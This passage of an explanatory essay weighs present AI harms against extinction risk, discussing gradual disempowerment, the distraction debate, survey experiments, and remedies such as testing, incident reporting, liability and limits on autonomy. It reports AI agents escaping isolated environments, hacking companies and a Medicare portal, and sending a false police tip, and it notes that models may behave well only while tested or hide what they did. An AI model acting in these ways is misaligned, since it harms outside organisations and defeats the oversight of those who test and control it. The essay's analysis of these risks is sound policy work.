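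Most of the documented harms don't obviously add up to an existential catastrophe. Angela Lipps lost her home and car after her wrongful arrest, and that damage can't fairly be called repaired. But her arrest doesn't make the next wrongful arrest harder to prevent, and her lawsuit may make prevention easier. Michigan and Australia stopped their fraud-detection schemes and paid people back, though far too late. Another hundred cases like these would be unjust, but they wouldn't necessarily bring a country closer to collapse.

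Other changes do make harm harder to repair. Idaho abolished the procedure its staff had used to correct budgets, and the Pentagon cut most of the people who worked on protecting civilians. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention the "liar's dividend", which lets someone dismiss real evidence of wrongdoing as a deepfake. If that became common, any kind of abuse would be harder to expose, including abuses of AI. Officials and voters can still reverse these changes, but doing so gets harder if they lack trustworthy evidence or staff who know how to do the work without software.

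### Could anyone see the threshold coming?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complicated to use. She replies that the world is complicated, and that this is a reason to track how harms in different sectors interact, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants researchers to test the idea with simulations. Her reply is reasonable, but she does not say where the critical thresholds are or what the early warning signs would be.

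The Flash Crash shows how hard this could be. The final findings came out on September 30, almost five months after the crash, according to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the CFTC, the US futures regulator. The investigators took that long even though they had detailed trading records and were explaining about half an hour of past events. A regulator watching for social collapse would have to predict the future. Climate scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but nobody can add things like public trust, job losses and cyberattacks into a meaningful total.

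Without a specified threshold, the hypothesis is also hard to refute. If society survives another ten years of AI scandals, a supporter can say that the threshold is still ahead. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's version avoids this problem, since a risk factor can raise the odds of a catastrophe without a threshold.

### Is a slow decline "existential"?

A slow decline can be an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. A terrible century followed by recovery would not count. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition many researchers use, writes that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", but a permanent and drastic loss, in the ordinary sense of those words, need not happen quickly. A society that drifted over 50 years into a dictatorship nobody could ever overthrow would have lost its future as surely as one that fell in a day.

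Critics object that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is at best mixed evidence for a lasting collapse, because the connections that spread the disruption so fast also helped countries share research and vaccines, and most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of her claim, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, and present harms support that version better.

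*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, gives a clearer reason why a decline might be permanent. As AI takes over more work and more decisions, governments and companies would depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. People might then lose the power to change course, even if no AI system attacked anyone. But this loss of power would happen because AI had become good enough to replace people. Some present failures may slow the process, because software that wrongly accuses thousands of people of fraud gives others a reason to keep humans in charge.

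### Resistance

Societies have absorbed a lot of damage from new technology partly because people fought back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* treat the public almost as spectators. He says the feedback in their accounts only makes things worse, whereas real people protest, strike and vote. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, so a failure in one place needn't happen everywhere. The European Union's stronger job protection and welfare systems, for instance, may help it cope with lost jobs.

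His criticism of Kasirzadeh is slightly unfair. She allows for partial recoveries and argues that each new disruption leaves society less able to correct itself. But when citizens in her account resist surveillance, governments watch them more closely, and she doesn't explain why the citizens would never win. *Gradual Disempowerment* comes closer to explaining this, because a government with automated security forces might not need to give in to protesters, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers.

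Jedlička doesn't think resistance makes the future safe. He suggests that the worst disruption could come from people's reaction to AI they expect but don't yet have, just as a sound bank can fail when frightened customers all withdraw their money at once. A mass movement against AI might force governments to fix what has gone wrong, but if it turned violent, it could also destroy an already weakened society.

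## Do present harms and extinction risk compete for attention and remedies?

Present harms and extinction risk probably compete for some money, expertise and legislative time, although nobody has measured how much. They don't seem to compete for public concern, and several remedies would help with both. This matters to anyone campaigning for governments to act on AI who has to decide what to ask for first.

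### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, complained in 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily M. Bender call problems such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography "the real threat of artificial intelligence". They also accuse AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

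Part of their case is outdated. They compare language models to enormous versions of the Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, and deny that the models can reason, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. But talk of extinction could take resources from people harmed today even if the risk is real, so their complaint still needs an answer.

*Nature* made a similar complaint in a June 2023 editorial, quoted in Price (2024), *Big bang, low bar*: "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

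Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replies that *Nature*'s editors ignored the basic safety rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse. Price suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction. Anyone who dismisses extinction risk therefore has to be extremely confident, and Price doubts that the editors had the expertise for that when leading AI scientists disagreed with them.

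Price is right that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention, but his rule doesn't determine how much. A regulator that can afford one more employee still has to choose between hiring someone to test frontier models and someone to audit welfare software. The choice depends partly on how much good each could do. Price wants people to work on both kinds of risk together.

People who worry about extinction can also use present victims, by mentioning a wrongful arrest only to win support for another cause. Campaigners have a reason to do this. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that warnings about extinction haven't mobilised the public for long, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about harms nearer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Choosing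 such examples is honest if the campaigner also wants to fix the problems. One test is whether they would still support appeal rights for benefit claimants after learning that these do nothing to prevent extinction.

### What the survey experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

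One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in writing from affecting the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

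This is how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings:

| Rating | Scale | First experiment to measure it | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

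If extinction stories distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and that fall of 0.42 didn't recur in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the threshold, while both results in the first row and the rise of 0.18 passed it.

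The published figures for the June result are compatible with an effect on perceived impact ranging from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Even a fall of 0.2 on a ten-point scale would be a very mild distraction. People who had just read about extinction still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than extinction.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Five headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage. People's ratings of their worries can also all rise together, whereas a foundation can't give the same dollar to two groups. Hoes made a narrower claim in a University of Zurich announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

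*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments do not show how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. Buolamwini's complaint was mostly about these effects.

### Money, expertise and laws

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction claim into steps. They reconstructed it as saying that extinction talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. They asked whether each effect occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms.

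They found little support for the claim. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings about extinction do. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. Companies evidently do respond to present problems, since Google took its Gemini image generator offline over biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

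The last example is weaker than it looks, because legislators had already spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs may exist. Cleaning bias out of training data, for instance, could be a priority for someone worried about present harms but do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

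They also rely on a study posted on an online forum in 2023, which looked at searches, funding and policy after extinction warnings became prominent that spring. In a simple statistical model of Google searches, when interest in extinction from AI was higher, interest in copyright was lower and interest in Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League was higher. For most topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Foundations continued to fund groups that work on present harms, and in November ten of them announced more than $200 million for such work. But nobody knows what they would have given without the warnings. Foundations can also take months to decide on a grant, so 2023 was too early to see much change.

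*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compared research on algorithmic harm with research on whether machines might deserve moral status. The two fields published similar amounts but differed substantially in funding and policy influence, so counting papers alone would not reveal the difference in resources. The comparison did not cover extinction risk, though, and it did not show that either field had taken money from the other.

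Other findings suggest that talk of extinction isn't the main influence on which harms get attention. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists focus more than researchers do on tangible harms to society, such as misinformation. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that the law and industry money partly determine what AI safety research covers, because companies work on problems that could get them fined and universities depend on companies for resources. If that's right, some present harms are neglected for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction.

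The European Union's AI Act is a good test of whether the two concerns compete. It sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses, which include face recognition at a distance, AI in surgical robots and some systems that control access to public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Such rules might have helped the Dutch parents wrongly accused over childcare benefits. But in May 2026 the EU postponed the rules. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the law and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. Meanwhile, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act since August 2026 and has begun with the companies that make the most capable models.

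The delay for benefit claimants has explanations that have nothing to do with extinction, though someone who believes the distraction claim could point out that regulators are already questioning OpenAI while claimants wait. Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow, and had published only one standard by October. The EU also wanted to reduce the burden on business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself time.

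### Do the remedies overlap?

Competition for resources matters less if the same remedies work for both problems, and people on both sides of the argument think many do. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that refocusing on present concerns would also help prevent longer-term dangers. Brauner and Chan, who take extinction seriously, agree that fixing current problems could help.

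Independent testing before deployment is an obvious candidate remedy. With it, hospitals would have known before relying on Epic's first sepsis model that it missed two-thirds of cases. A hospital could have run the model on its own patients without showing clinicians the alerts, then compared the alerts with the eventual diagnoses, at no risk to the patients.

Testing could similarly reveal that a highly capable system makes too many mistakes, or that it can do something dangerous, such as break into secure computers. It is weaker evidence about the system's goals, because a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Testing can also cause harm. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run. Testers of such systems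 therefore need secure containment, which was unnecessary for a sepsis model. Using more outside testers would make the results more trustworthy, but each new laboratory is another place from which the system might escape.

### Incident reporting

When Cruise reported its San Francisco crash to federal regulators, it left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. If the law had required the company to hand over the car's video automatically, regulators would have known from the start and could have taken the cars off the road sooner.

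Reports of small escapes by highly capable systems could warn people of a larger one while there is still time to respond. But companies have been slow to give such warnings. Fischer and Presta say OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google disclosed the Gemini hacks after nearly two months, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

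No federal law in the US clearly requires companies to report these escapes. The main state and European rules are:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Starts in early 2027 |
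| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Starts in early 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most capable general models | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Unclear until the high-risk rules apply |

The state laws define a critical incident so narrowly that no escape so far has clearly qualified, according to Fischer and Presta. That is a serious gap, because the most useful warnings come before anyone gets hurt.

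European law is broader but disputed. OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office judged that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its incident, and Anthropic too little about its model gaining access to three outside organisations, and asked both for more. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such cases. Fischer and Presta doubt that the law required OpenAI to report the attack, since it killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. Herbosch thinks it did, but warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) that future incidents may fall outside the law. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about a separate security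 incident involving RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems is even less certain. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026, as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the rules for those systems, so the duty may achieve little before December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that these reports go to national authorities, while reports about the most capable models go to the AI Office. So even though the EU chose incident reporting for both problems, it set up separate channels that may need separate staff.

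Reporting also depends on someone noticing the incident. It took two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, and if a system deliberately hid what it had done, people might never find out.

### Liability

Stricter liability makes an organisation bear more of the harm it causes, which changes the calculation in the earlier model of incentives. Michigan's $20 million settlement comes to roughly $1,000 for each fully automatic fraud finding that the state reversed. If the agency had expected to pay that from the beginning, phoning employers before accusing anyone would have been cheaper.

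Companies are harder to hold responsible when an AI agent acts autonomously, partly because the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta say that nobody can identify a clear responsible party when an AI system acts by itself, so the companies mostly escape responsibility. Lawmakers could close this gap by making developers liable for the damage their agents do, whatever the developers intended.

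However strict the law is, a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion wants to deploy a system with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, or 2 percent of the expected harm. And after an extinction, nobody would be alive to sue. Fines for near misses would be a better deterrent, because the company could afford to pay them and courts would still exist to impose them.

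### Limits on autonomy

Limits on autonomy restrict where a system can act or what it can do without human approval. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for, including the Florida road where Naibel Benavides Leon died. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot there, the driver would have had to steer and might not have reached for his phone.

The developer of a highly capable agent can similarly block its access to the internet or make it ask before it deletes files or spends money. These limits can work even if nobody knows what the agent is trying to do. An agent that can't reach other companies' computers can't attack them, whether it is hostile or merely confused.

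But unlike Autopilot, which would never have looked for a way around its limits, OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated environment. Human approval is also a weak safeguard if someone has to approve hundreds of requests a day. Limits make an agent less useful to customers, so companies have a reason to loosen them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed a White House accord this year committing them to four layers of controls and audits. They describe it as a form of self-governance, which may not survive a race with a competitor.

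### Remedies that help with only one problem

Some remedies address only present harms or only extinction risk. A quick and fair appeal would have helped Tammy Dobbs when the Arkansas algorithm cut her home care, but it would not stop an AI system from seeking power. Research on detecting hidden goals could be essential for controlling a very capable system, but it would not have helped Angela Lipps, because the face recognition software that led police to her had no hidden goals.

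Some remedies may conflict. Better software would prevent many of today's mistakes, but many people who fear extinction want to slow the development of more capable AI. A pause in training the largest models would not help someone accused of fraud because of a welfare agency's ten-year-old software.

Some critics argue that separate work on extinction is unnecessary. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as recklessness and poor regulation, which we already have good reasons to correct. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may need to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They add that if every mistake with a technology counts as a human failing, the argument becomes trivially true and gives no guidance.

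Their reply seems right. Telling engineers to be less reckless won't show them how to find out whether a model is hiding its goals. One law could require testing and incident reports for both kinds of system, but the government would still need welfare lawyers to handle the appeals and machine-learning researchers to look for hidden goals.
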